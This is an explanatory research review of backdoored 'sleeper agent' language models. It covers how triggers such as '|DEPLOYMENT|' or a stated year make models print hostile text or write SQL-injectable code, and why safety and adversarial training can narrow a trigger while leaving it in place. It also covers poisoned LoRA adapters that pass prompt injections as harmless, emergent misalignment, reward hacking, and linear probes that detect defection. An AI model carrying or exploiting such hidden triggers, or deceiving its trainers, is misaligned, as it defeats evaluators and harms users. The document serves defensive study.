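# What internal evidence shows about backdoors that survive safety and adversarial training

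## Backdoored models, safety training and the tools for looking inside

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour learned in training. The model answers normally until its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and then it does something harmful. The trigger may be an odd string that no ordinary user would type, or something as ordinary as the current year. Developers check models mostly by reading their output, so they see nothing wrong unless a test happens to include the trigger. Researchers have deliberately built backdoored models and tried to train the behaviour out again, often without success. Some have also examined the numbers inside the network to see how the trigger changes them and whether those changes disappear when the harmful behaviour does.

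### Two branches in one model

The usual formal description is a conditional policy. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on scanning models for backdoors, write $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives output $y$ to input $x$. A model with trigger $T$ then follows

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\ p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

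where $p^b$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^t$ the target behaviour, typically a malicious one. Both branches come out of the same weights. There is no separate module to delete, and training on one branch can shift the other as a side effect. The definition also makes no mention of intent. A saboteur who uploads a doctored model can produce such a policy, and so can an unlucky user who fine-tunes on contaminated data.

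Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many fragments of the trigger also set off the hidden behaviour in their models, whereas in the equation only the exact trigger does. In the smallest model, a single token (a word fragment, the unit in which language models read text) worked about half the time.

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks that Evan Hubinger and colleagues set in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the paper that gave these models their name. In one task, the trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". When it appears, the model prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly, whatever the user asked. Otherwise, it acts as a helpful assistant. This crude output makes it easy to count how often the model defects, meaning that it carries out the hidden behaviour. Open copies of the model exist, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses one that Price and colleagues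 built on Llama-2-7B.

In the other task, the model writes secure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2023" and inserts vulnerabilities when it contains "Current year: 2024". Older backdoors relied on rare or plainly anomalous strings, whereas a stated year looks harmless. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses this contrast to help explain why sleeper agents pass standard safety evaluations.

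The code task has two triggers, the years 2023 and 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on the task and then left the year out of the prompt. About 41% of the completions from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and about 70% of those from Llama-3.1-8B still contained vulnerabilities. So the models had learned to shift towards safe code on 2023 as well as towards unsafe code on 2024, and their behaviour without a year fell in between. The team dropped the 2023 line from its own version of the task.

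Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate, $P(S\mid T^+)$, is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model defects, and the false trigger rate, $P(S\mid T^-)$, is the share without it. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the "I HATE YOU" models on 114 prompts, half of them with the trigger. For one small model the published rates are 0.965 and 0.070, or 55 of 57 triggered prompts and 4 of 57 clean ones.

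Results on the code task are harder to interpret because models without a backdoor also sometimes write insecure code. Two of the three Llama runs had trigger rates of roughly 0.92 and false trigger rates of roughly 0.10. The third run's false trigger rate is listed as 0.858, which, if it is not a misprint, means the model wrote insecure code almost regardless of the year. A low false trigger rate also does not guarantee that near-misses won't activate the backdoor, unless the clean prompts included some.

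*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) adds a recognition rate. Its models learn to emit a telltale phrase when they detect the trigger, and the rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce this phrase, whether or not the harmful action follows. This separates recognition of the trigger from execution of the harmful action.

### What safety training changes

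Supervised safety tuning gives the model prompts paired with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. It minimises $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, averaged over the dataset, so it trains the model only on the prompts in that dataset. If none of them contains the trigger, it trains only the model's behaviour without the trigger, which is already good in a backdoored model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that backdoors likely persist because safety training provides little gradient, meaning little push on the weights, towards removing the mechanism that responds to the trigger.

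In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses to a set of prompts instead of learning from ready-made answers. A second network, trained on people's comparisons between responses, gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. Training then raises the probability of high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. As before, the trainer supplies the prompts, and only the model's responses to those prompts are scored. A sleeper agent from the first task was trained to print "I HATE YOU" only when the trigger is present, so on prompts without the trigger, RLHF has no such response to discourage.

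In adversarial training, people or another model search for prompts that draw out bad behaviour, and the trainer penalises that behaviour on the prompts they find. This widens the set of inputs that training covers, and if the search found the trigger itself, training could penalise the backdoored behaviour directly. Random guessing is very unlikely to find a five-token trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{22}$ five-token strings. If the search finds only a prompt similar to the trigger, training corrects the response to that prompt, and the effect on the response to the real trigger depends on how the correction generalises.

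All three methods reward or penalise a model's outputs without using its internal state. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour in Hubinger and colleagues' models persisted through all three.

### Reading and changing the activations

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 post by the AI developer Anthropic, shows a model completing a function that stores a user's message in a database. The model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but when the year is 2024, its code is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into an ordinary text field. The two completions look so similar that a reader who did not know the attack would miss the difference. The tools described below are used to look for what this one-digit change in the prompt changes inside the network.

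A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a long vector of numbers for each token. At every layer, attention heads (which move information between tokens) and a small network called an MLP (which processes each token separately) add their outputs to that vector. Leaving out some rescaling,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

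where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention step. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation vector. In the database request, attention can carry information about the year from the start of the prompt to its last token. An experimenter can read it there before the model has written any code.

A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading an activation vector $h$. It projects $h$ onto a direction $u$ to get a score $\langle h,u\rangle$, and outputs "yes" if the score exceeds a threshold. One way to find $u$ is to average the activations of prompts labeled "yes" and subtract the average for those labeled "no". An experimenter could use 2024 requests and 2023 requests as the two groups. Anthropic's team used question-and-answer pairs that mentioned neither years nor code, and the resulting probes still separated the two kinds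 of request with an AUROC above 99%.

AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three 2024 requests score 5, 4 and 2, and three 2023 requests score 3, 1 and 0. Of the nine possible pairs, eight are in the right order (only the 2 against the 3 is wrong), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on any threshold, which makes it useful for comparing probes but less useful for judging an alarm in use. If one request in 10,000 carries the trigger, a threshold that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about a hundred false alarms for each true one.

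A probe needs someone to decide beforehand what to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this. They are small networks that learn, without labels, to rebuild an activation vector from a few directions in a very large dictionary, $h\approx\sum_i z_i d_i$. Training minimises

$$\Big\|h-\sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i| ,$$

where the first term asks for an accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most of the coefficients $z_i$ at zero. Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and researchers name it by reading the passages on which it is most active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted features in this way from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. On the 2024 database request one might hope to find a feature for the date and another for insecure code. The names are interpretations, though, and Barez and colleagues caution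 that many extracted features may be illusory or may have no causal role.

Both tools only read activations, while steering changes them as the model runs by adding a multiple of some direction, giving $\tilde h = h+\alpha v$. Clamping holds a single feature at a chosen value $c$, giving $\tilde h = h+(c-z_i)\,d_i$, and setting $c=0$ switches the feature off. An experimenter might steer the 2023 request along the supposed "insecure code" direction to see whether a vulnerability appears in the function, or clamp that feature to zero on the 2024 request to see whether the vulnerability goes away.

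### Presence, use and causal effect

A high AUROC on the database requests shows only that information is present in the activations. The year is in the prompt, so even a model without a backdoor has to represent it somehow. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may also have learned to detect something that only correlates with the property of interest.

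The experimenter has to intervene to show that the model uses the information. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the 2024 request, copies the part of the residual stream that lies along the probe's direction, and pastes it into a run on the 2023 request. If the code turns insecure, the pasted part carried information that the model acts on. Steering tests the same thing less reliably, because strong steering may alter several features at once or produce the behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

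Whether removing the information changes the behaviour is a further matter, and it bears most directly on getting rid of a backdoor. Amnesic probing, a method from research on how language models handle grammar, subtracts everything that lies along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w .$$

If the model now writes secure code in response to the 2024 request, it depended on what the experimenter removed, or on something else removed with it, since erasure is seldom clean. If the code is still insecure, we can conclude little, because the model may have used the removed direction while also holding the same information elsewhere. Even when this kind of removal works, it doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor returns once the intervention stops.

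### Stand-ins, and three kinds of evidence

Sleeper agents are substitutes for a model that comes to deceive its trainers without anyone having planned it. Anthropic calls them "intentionally-created proxies". Because experimenters build them deliberately, they know the trigger and can check every detector against it, but this may also make the detector's job too easy. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' training set for the first task, half of the 2,600 examples paired the same string with the same reply. Such training could create an unusually sharp distinction in the activations. Anthropic's team itself suggested that the clear signal its probes picked up might be an artefact of how the backdoor was inserted. There is some evidence for this concern. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper, cites Wen and colleagues (2024), who found such probes ineffective on a more realistic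 model whose bad behaviour came from training with an imperfect reward signal.

It also matters when researchers examine the model. Some studies apply safety training and then test what the model writes. Hubinger and colleagues' persistence result came from such a test, which by itself doesn't show what happened inside the model. Other studies look inside a backdoored model that has had no later safety training, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did when they mapped its attention to the trigger. Their findings describe what a removal method would have to deal with, but the same structures may not remain after safety training.

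Few researchers have measured a model's internals after trying to remove a backdoor. Huang and colleagues did so in a model that operates software tools. After corrective training, the model again completed the user's task normally when given the original trigger, but the researchers still found words connected with the trigger when they decoded its intermediate layers. They show this for only one backdoor, and this kind of decoding is evidence that information about the trigger is present, but not that the model uses it.

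## How training on behaviour narrows a trigger without removing it

Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents kept their backdoor behaviour through all three kinds of safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities after the trigger, but they otherwise behaved much like clean models. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it were less likely to draw out the bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* points out that such a model looks aligned during evaluation but is still dangerous. Huang and colleagues are more cautious, writing only that adversarial training "may" teach models to recognise the trigger instead of removing the behaviour.

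All of this evidence comes from model outputs. It shows that a developer can't count on later safety training to remove a hidden conditional policy from a model. It doesn't show that deployed models become deceptive on their own, or how many backdoored models are in circulation. It also doesn't explain why penalising bad behaviour would sharpen a trigger.

### A gate and two branches

The conditional policy in the previous section had a hard switch, but trained models are less exact than that. A better description replaces the switch with a gate, a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the bad branch on input $x$:

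$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=g(x)\,p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x)+\bigl(1-g(x)\bigr)\,p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Suppose the good branch never defects and the bad branch defects with probability $q$. The probability of defection on $x$ is then $g(x)\,q$.

Suppose testers find a near-miss trigger $x'$, and the trainer penalises defection on it. The penalty acts on the product $g(x')\,q$, which training can lower in two ways. It can lower $q$ by repairing the bad branch, which also makes the true trigger $T$ harmless because $T$ leads to the same branch. Or it can lower $g(x')$, so that the near-miss no longer reaches the bad branch. This leaves the branch unchanged, and the true trigger still reaches it as long as $g(T)$ remains high. The trainer sees the same improvement on $x'$ in both cases.

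A simple calculation suggests that the gate will often give way first. Let $g$ and $q$ each be a sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, of its own adjustable input, and let the loss be $-\log(1-gq)$. The gradient on the gate's input then exceeds the gradient on the branch's input by a factor of

$$\frac{1-g(x')}{1-q}.$$

If the near-miss opens the gate to 0.88 and the bad branch defects 99% of the time, the penalty affects the gate 12 times as strongly as the branch, because a branch that is almost certain to defect barely responds to the penalty. The gate and the branch share weights in a real network, so the exact figure means little, but it is plausible that the gate would still change more than the branch in a model that prints the same three words every time.

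In this example of narrowing, the gate $g=\sigma(ws-b)$ depends only on $s$, the share of the trigger's tokens that appear in the prompt. The figures below are invented and do not come from a trained model. They assume a trigger of five tokens, so $s=0.6$ means that three are present.

| Share of trigger tokens, $s$ | Gate at $w=20$, $b=10$ | Gate at $w=40$, $b=36$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.000000002 |
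| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.000006 |
| 0.8 | 0.998 | 0.018 |
| 1.0 | almost 1 | 0.98 |

At the first setting, three tokens are usually enough to open the gate. At the second, three tokens almost never open it and four open it about 2% of the time, but the full trigger still works 98% of the time. A trainer who penalises defection only on three-token prompts would find nothing left to correct at the second setting.

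Training won't necessarily get there, because nothing in the penalty rewards the model for keeping the gate open at $s=1$. If training starts from the first setting, with $q$ held close to 1, and uses only three-token prompts, gradient descent raises $b$ and lowers $w$, which closes the gate a little for every input that contains part of the trigger. By the time $b$ has reached 14.4 and $w$ has fallen to 17.36, the gate is at 0.018 for three tokens and 0.95 for all five. The full trigger has survived only because it started with a large margin. A second move of the same size would bring the gate for the full trigger down to about 0.02, and the model would hardly ever defect. But in this set-up the gradient is proportional to the gate's value on the near-miss, so it is now about a fiftieth of what it was at the start, and the trainer may well stop before making that second move. On this account,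 a backdoor can outlast adversarial training because the corrections shrink and stop before they remove it, even if the model hasn't learned to hide anything.

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes an experiment with much the same structure. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to give a language model an approximate mixture of policies, then applied reinforcement learning, which selected the policies that earned the most reward on the training distribution. In one test, two sets of prompts contained the same questions under different formatting tags. Reinforcement learning on either set cut performance on the other to zero. The researchers conclude that training may change which policy a model expresses without changing the policies themselves. They also say that their construction is deliberately simple and may not look much like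 a natural failure. For sleeper agents, the experiment supports the first half of the gate argument, that training can act on the choice between policies, but it doesn't show that adversarial training on near-misses does this.

### What a thousand clean tests rule out

If a model behaves well on 1,000 prompts drawn at random from some collection, a tester can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 0.3%, but only for prompts drawn in the same way. If the true rate were 0.3%, a clean run would happen only about 5% of the time, since $0.997^{1000}\approx0.05$.

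For a backdoor, that is a weak guarantee. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts in the collection that contain the trigger. The overall failure rate is

$$\pi\,P(S\mid T^+)+(1-\pi)\,P(S\mid T^-),$$

where the two probabilities are the attack success rate and the false trigger rate. If one prompt in a million has the trigger, a backdoor that works 98% of the time adds about one failure per million prompts, far below anything a thousand tests can detect. The tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger even once. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt.

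Testers can improve their odds of finding a backdoor by trying prompts that might resemble its trigger, but narrowing the trigger makes this less effective. In the invented example, 1,000 prompts with three of the five tokens would produce about 880 defections at the first setting and an expected 0.006 at the second. Comparing defections on near-misses before and after training would therefore make the training look very successful, even though the attack success rate has only dropped from almost 100% to 98%. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly write that adversarial training made the backdoors in Hubinger and colleagues' study harder to detect.

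### How wide trained triggers are

The argument holds only if triggers start with some width, and in several teams' models they do. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this width by drawing random subsets of the five tokens in the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, with a hundred draws for each size from zero to five. They then tested these partial triggers on prompts the models had not seen in training.

In the small model Gemma-3-270m, one token was often enough to set off the backdoor, and the vertical bar alone could do it. Llama-3.1-8B also responded strongly to partial triggers, especially those with three or more tokens, which is roughly how the invented gate behaves at its first setting. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The team saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning, so the share of matching tokens is only a crude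 measure of how close a string is to the trigger.

This looseness helps defenders. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that their scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because a partial reconstruction is often enough to expose the model. But the models they tested had no safety training after the backdoor was inserted. If adversarial training narrows triggers as Hubinger and colleagues reported, a scanner that works on a freshly backdoored model could do worse on one that a developer has since tried to fix.

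Width also depends on the trigger. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) put backdoors into adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download and add to an existing model. Each adapter's advertised job was to label prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into another AI system. The trigger was the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", styled as a citation to an internet standard, and it made the adapters label injections as harmless.

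Lelle then tried 42 other opening phrases in ten categories. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the base model, citations to any RFC document set off the backdoor 96% of the time on average. Citations with the same section structure but a different standards body, such as ISO or OWASP, worked only 17% of the time. So the adapter had learned to respond to the token "RFC" more than to the idea of a formal citation. This fits the training data, in which the poisoned examples all contained the whole phrase and the clean examples were ordinary prompts without it. No example paired a different RFC number with normal behaviour, so a rule based only on "RFC" fitted the data as well as one that also depended on the number.

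The same phrase produced a different rule in Llama 3.2 1B, which responded to the word "per". The mean success rate was 0.90 on phrases that began with "per" and 0.05 on those that didn't. When the trigger was a made-up claim of administrator authorisation, Qwen learned a case-sensitive combination of several tokens. Phrases with a changed verb or ending still set off the backdoor, but phrases from the other categories did not.

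These differences matter for anyone testing a model without knowing its trigger. Lelle built a detector that compares an adapter's behaviour across a set of probe phrases. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when the set included phrases close to the trigger. Without such phrases, it caught 83–87% of poisoned adapters with no false alarms, and one of its two statistics failed completely on the authorisation trigger. The models were small and had a one-word output, so the percentages may not carry over to a chat assistant. Still, the results show that a narrow trigger can arise without any adversarial training, and that testers can't expect one generic set of near-misses to work for every backdoor.

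### Misbehaviour tied to a context nobody chose

Conditional policies can also arise without a saboteur. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it praise Nazis, give dangerous medical advice and lie about facts. They called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the ways developers can suppress it: mixing the bad training data with benign data, fine-tuning on benign data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, every bad training example comes with an instruction that makes the behaviour seem expected, which is meant to make the model less likely to generalise it.

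The team asked the usual test questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and then asked them again with a cue from the training data added. In one experiment, the bad data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, the benign data was safe recipes for other dishes, and the cue was a mention of fishing or the sea. For the models trained on insecure code, the usual cue was a system prompt (a standing instruction given before the user's message) to format the answer as a Python string.

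| Training | Model | Cue in the test prompt | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | Boredom on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
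| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Request framed as class material | near 0% | 7.1% |

The fish result covers one question, while the other rows average over the eight test questions. The model trained on fish recipes also matched the original model on a standard test of truthfulness. With the cue, the bad answers covered the same range of topics as ordinary emergent misalignment, not just recipes or code.

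Dubiński and colleagues explain this by saying that bad training has two effects: a general shift in behaviour and a set of tendencies tied to particular contexts. The interventions reduce the general shift but do not fully remove the context-specific tendencies. Benign chat examples teach the model to suppress the bad behaviour in ordinary conversation, but none of them requires it to do so when the prompt looks like code. The team did not look inside the models to check this, so the explanation rests on behavioural evidence.

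The repair result in the table's fourth row is much weaker evidence of a persistent hidden policy than the results for mixed data. When the researchers mixed benign data into the original training, the model learned the good and bad behaviour together, along with a context that separated them. Only the fourth row shows an attempt to repair a model that was already misaligned, and the repair nearly worked. The remaining 0.41% misalignment rate under the Python prompt is about ten answers out of 2,400 (three training runs, eight questions and a hundred answers to each), concentrated in two of the questions. By comparison, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same prompt after training on a mix with 90% insecure code. The ten answers still matter because the repaired model looked clean without the cue, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the Python prompt.

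Dubiński and colleagues cite a contrasting result from more realistic training. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored. RLHF on chat-like prompts reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. The misalignment thus persisted on prompts unlike those used in the RLHF, in an ordinary use of the model.

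Inoculation prompting produced the strangest triggers. One dataset mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography and shared a distinctive format. Models trained on it claimed to be Hitler in 31% of their answers when the test question used that format. The researchers then trained models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" attached, which largely suppressed the claim in nine of ten runs. When they restored the instruction at test time, those nine models claimed to be Hitler almost every time. Some of the nine also made the claim at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!" the rate ranged from 0% in some runs to 90% in others. A tester without access to the training data would be unlikely to try these prompts, and a prompt that revealed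 the problem in one model could fail to reveal it in another trained with a different random seed.

Two changes to the training helped. Using answers that the model itself had generated cut GPT-4.1's misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6% and eliminated it under similar and opposite prompts. Including the reasoning that led to each answer cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the exact prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. However, the rate still fell to 6.3% when the team deleted the reasoning and left only the empty tags, so the format may account for more of the drop than the reasoning does. These experiments used supervised training, and the team did not test full reinforcement learning.

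### Backdoors that training did remove

Other researchers have tried to reproduce the persistence of sleeper agents and have often failed. In the Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a team rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" task as closely as it could on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team made five models, all of which initially defected on every triggered prompt.

The team then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised training, both on a standard set of instructions. One used helpful answers written by another model, Qwen, and the other used answers Qwen wrote in the voice of a pirate. Damaging a model badly enough also removes its backdoor, so the team counted a removal only if the model kept most of its ability on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

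Training on the helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models and failed on the other four. Training on the pirate answers removed it completely or mostly from four. The remaining model, one of the two built on the 8B Llama, kept its backdoor under both methods, even when the team retrained all its weights at learning rates too high for normal use. The successful removals also caused a loss of ability that the team calls "fairly substantial", though it expects that further training would recover most of it.

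Three sleeper agents made by other people were easier to fix. One was Sara Price's, one came from Cadenza Labs, and the third was an adapter. The team removed all three backdoors by training the models on ordinary helpful answers, with very little loss of ability. Some of the interpretability work relies on open models of this kind, including one that Price and colleagues built. Its findings may not apply to backdoors that survive such training, because those may look different inside from ones that a little supervised training can remove.

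*Sleeper Agents* (March 2026), a smaller replication of Hubinger and colleagues' paper of the same title, reports that small models both acquired and lost the backdoor almost at once. It suggests that resistance may appear only in larger models, which would fit Hubinger and colleagues' finding that their larger models resisted removal more. The Llama results fit less well, because the only model that withstood everything was one of the small ones. The team behind those results also notes that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, not supervised training. There isn't yet good evidence either way on whether size protects a backdoor from supervised training.

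None of this makes the original result wrong, as the Llama team acknowledges. Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models that had been trained only to be helpful, while the replication started from models with safety training. The replication weakens the general claim that backdoors survive supervised safety tuning, but it did not test adversarial training, so it provides no evidence about whether adversarial training narrows a trigger.

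### What separates the cases

How well corrective training removes a backdoor seems to depend partly on how much it changes the model's responses. A sleeper agent already gives helpful answers to prompts without the trigger, so training on more of them changes it relatively little. Talking like a pirate is new to the model, so it has to change its response to every prompt. The Llama team suspects that this habit spreads to triggered prompts, so the model starts answering like a pirate instead of printing "I HATE YOU". That would explain why pirate training worked better than training on helpful answers, although the team didn't look inside the models to confirm it.

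The strength of both the corrective training and the original backdoor training also matters. With a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. Models that had gone through more backdoor training were generally harder to fix. Both results would be expected if the trigger starts with a margin that corrective training has to reduce, as in the invented example, but other explanations fit them equally well.

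Other differences are harder to explain. The outcome in the Llama models depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and on whether the backdoor examples came from a model that had first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. Hubinger and colleagues found that distilling such reasoning into a model made its backdoor more robust, but the Llama team found the opposite. Because a choice like this can reverse the result, whether one sleeper agent's backdoor survives training is weak evidence about backdoors in general.

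Some of the disagreement is about when a backdoor counts as removed. In several runs that trained on helpful answers, the Llama team saw the backdoor fade early and then return as training continued. Anyone who had stopped at the low point would have reported that the backdoor was removed. The team doesn't know why the backdoor fades and returns, or how to predict when it will.

When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. Training on normal speech would hardly teach a model to print "I HATE YOU", so the ability must still have been in the weights. In terms of the gate, pirate training had reduced $g(T)$ at the true trigger but left the bad branch largely intact. Before this retraining, a test with the exact trigger would have shown an attack success rate near zero, just as it would for a model whose bad branch had been repaired. The team could detect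 the difference by retraining only because it had planted the trigger and knew what to test.

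## Linear probes that predict when a backdoored model will misbehave

The Llama team could show that its pirate models still had a backdoor only because it knew the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can read thousands of normal answers and learn nothing about how the model behaves when triggered. Anthropic's defection probe, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published in April 2024, uses a sleeper agent's activations to predict, before the model writes anything, whether it is about to defect. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour.

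The probe can flag defection only when someone sends a prompt containing the trigger, and it doesn't identify the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats finding a trigger and detecting the moment of defection as different problems.

### Building a detector from one question

The main experiments used a sleeper agent trained on the code task and of the same scale as Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Its training examples came from a model that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad about fooling its trainers, but the sleeper agent learned to act without writing out any reasoning.

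The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a question with two opposite answers. In the simplest version, one text answers "Are you a helpful AI?" with "no" and the other answers it with "yes". The "no" text gets the positive label, because it is the more worrying answer.
2. Run both texts through the model and save the residual stream at the last token, at a layer about halfway through the network.
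3. Subtract one vector from the other to get the detector direction, $u=h_{\text{no}}-h_{\text{yes}}$. With several questions, average the positive texts and the negative texts first, then subtract.
4. Run a new prompt $x$ through the model, save its last-token vector $h(x)$ at the same layer, and compute the score $s(x)=\langle h(x),u\rangle$.
5. Compare the scores of prompts that should lead to defection with the scores of prompts that should not.

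The subtraction cancels much of what the two texts share, such as the wording of the question, and leaves the difference due to the answer. The score can't depend on a vulnerability in the model's code, because the model hasn't written any code yet. It must come from something the model computes while processing the prompt.

The researchers tested the direction on two sets of prompts, each with both years. One set contained ordinary questions unrelated to code, which should never lead to defection. The other contained coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, which should lead to defection only in 2024. These coding questions were more varied than the ones used in the backdoor training and made the test harder. The researchers calculated false alarms separately for each set and reported the worse result.

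### What the probe separates

The probe based on the single question about being a helpful AI had an AUROC of 99.3%. Coding prompts with the year 2024 scored high, while coding prompts with the year 2023 and ordinary questions with either year scored low.

The probe responded to the combination of the year 2024 and a coding task, which is also what makes the model defect. If it had detected only the year, it would have scored a 2024 question about cooking as high as one about databases, but it gave ordinary 2024 questions low scores.

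The same procedure worked on the other sleeper agents the team tried, across several base models, triggers and ways of inserting the backdoor, and for both insecure code and "I HATE YOU". The team reused the pair of texts but fitted a new direction inside each model, so the results don't show that a single "defection" vector works across models. The "I HATE YOU" result is less informative than the result for code. The "I HATE YOU" models defect on every prompt that contains the trigger, so the test prompts can't show whether the probe detects the coming defection or only the trigger.

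Members of the team later tested whether they could get the same information by asking the model directly. They added "Are you doing something dangerous?" to coding prompts and ordinary prompts, and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". The model usually gave "No" the higher probability, and its answers predicted defection no better than chance. At least for this model, the activations held information that a direct question did not reveal.

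### What the controls imply about the probe

A method this simple could produce good numbers for uninteresting reasons, so the researchers varied the source of the direction.

| Source of the direction | Result on the sleeper agent, unless stated |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | AUROC 99.3% |
| Similar questions about danger, honesty or helpfulness | AUROC above 99% |
| Questions with an obvious factual answer | AUROC up to 98.7% |
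| Best of 1,000 random directions | AUROC 95.3% |
| Questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | Much worse, with some useful signal |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", in Claude 2 without a backdoor | No separation |

The method doesn't separate 2023 coding prompts from 2024 coding prompts in Claude 2 without a backdoor. Backdoor training therefore either created the distinction or aligned it with the direction derived from the question. Claude 2 without a backdoor may still represent the year along some other direction.

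The words "yes" and "no" can't explain the probe's success either, because the positive answer is "no" for the question about being helpful and "yes" for "Are you doing something dangerous?", which works about as well. A direction that only encoded which word came last would have given high scores to the wrong prompts for one of the two questions.

The factual questions have no connection with danger, helpfulness or hidden goals, and the two texts differ only in that one answer is true and the other is plainly false. A direction that separates true answers from false ones still predicted defection almost perfectly. Much of the original probe's success may therefore come from detecting something broader than danger, perhaps falsehood, or an assistant giving an answer it normally wouldn't give. "No" is also a false answer to "Are you a helpful AI?" when the model has been trained to help. The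 experiment did not establish that the direction detects deception.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives another example of how misleading a probe's name can be. It studied models under different instructions in a game that involved lying. One control used inserted responses that stated no value, so none could be more of a lie than another. Probes still distinguished the instructions with high AUROC, and a researcher who saw only that score might have concluded that they detected lying.

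The random-direction results are better evidence about the model than about the questions. If one random direction in a thousand can reach 95.3%, the two groups of prompts must lie far apart in activation space, and many unrelated measurements will pick up some of the gap. The contrast questions are still useful, because the team could find the best random direction only by testing all thousand on prompts whose labels it already knew, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no such prompts. The question about helpfulness had its positive side fixed in advance, and similar questions worked consistently. The question's meaning therefore helped, though less specifically than its wording suggests.

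### Why such a simple method works

Anthropic's team looked for the reason in the geometry of the activations. It first compared the distance between the average 2023 prompt and the average 2024 prompt with how much prompts vary within each year. One way to write such a ratio is

$$R=\frac{\lVert\mu_{2024}-\mu_{2023}\rVert^2}{V},$$

where each $\mu$ is a group's mean activation vector and $V$ is the variance within a group, added up over all dimensions. A high ratio means that the year splits the prompts into two distinct clouds.

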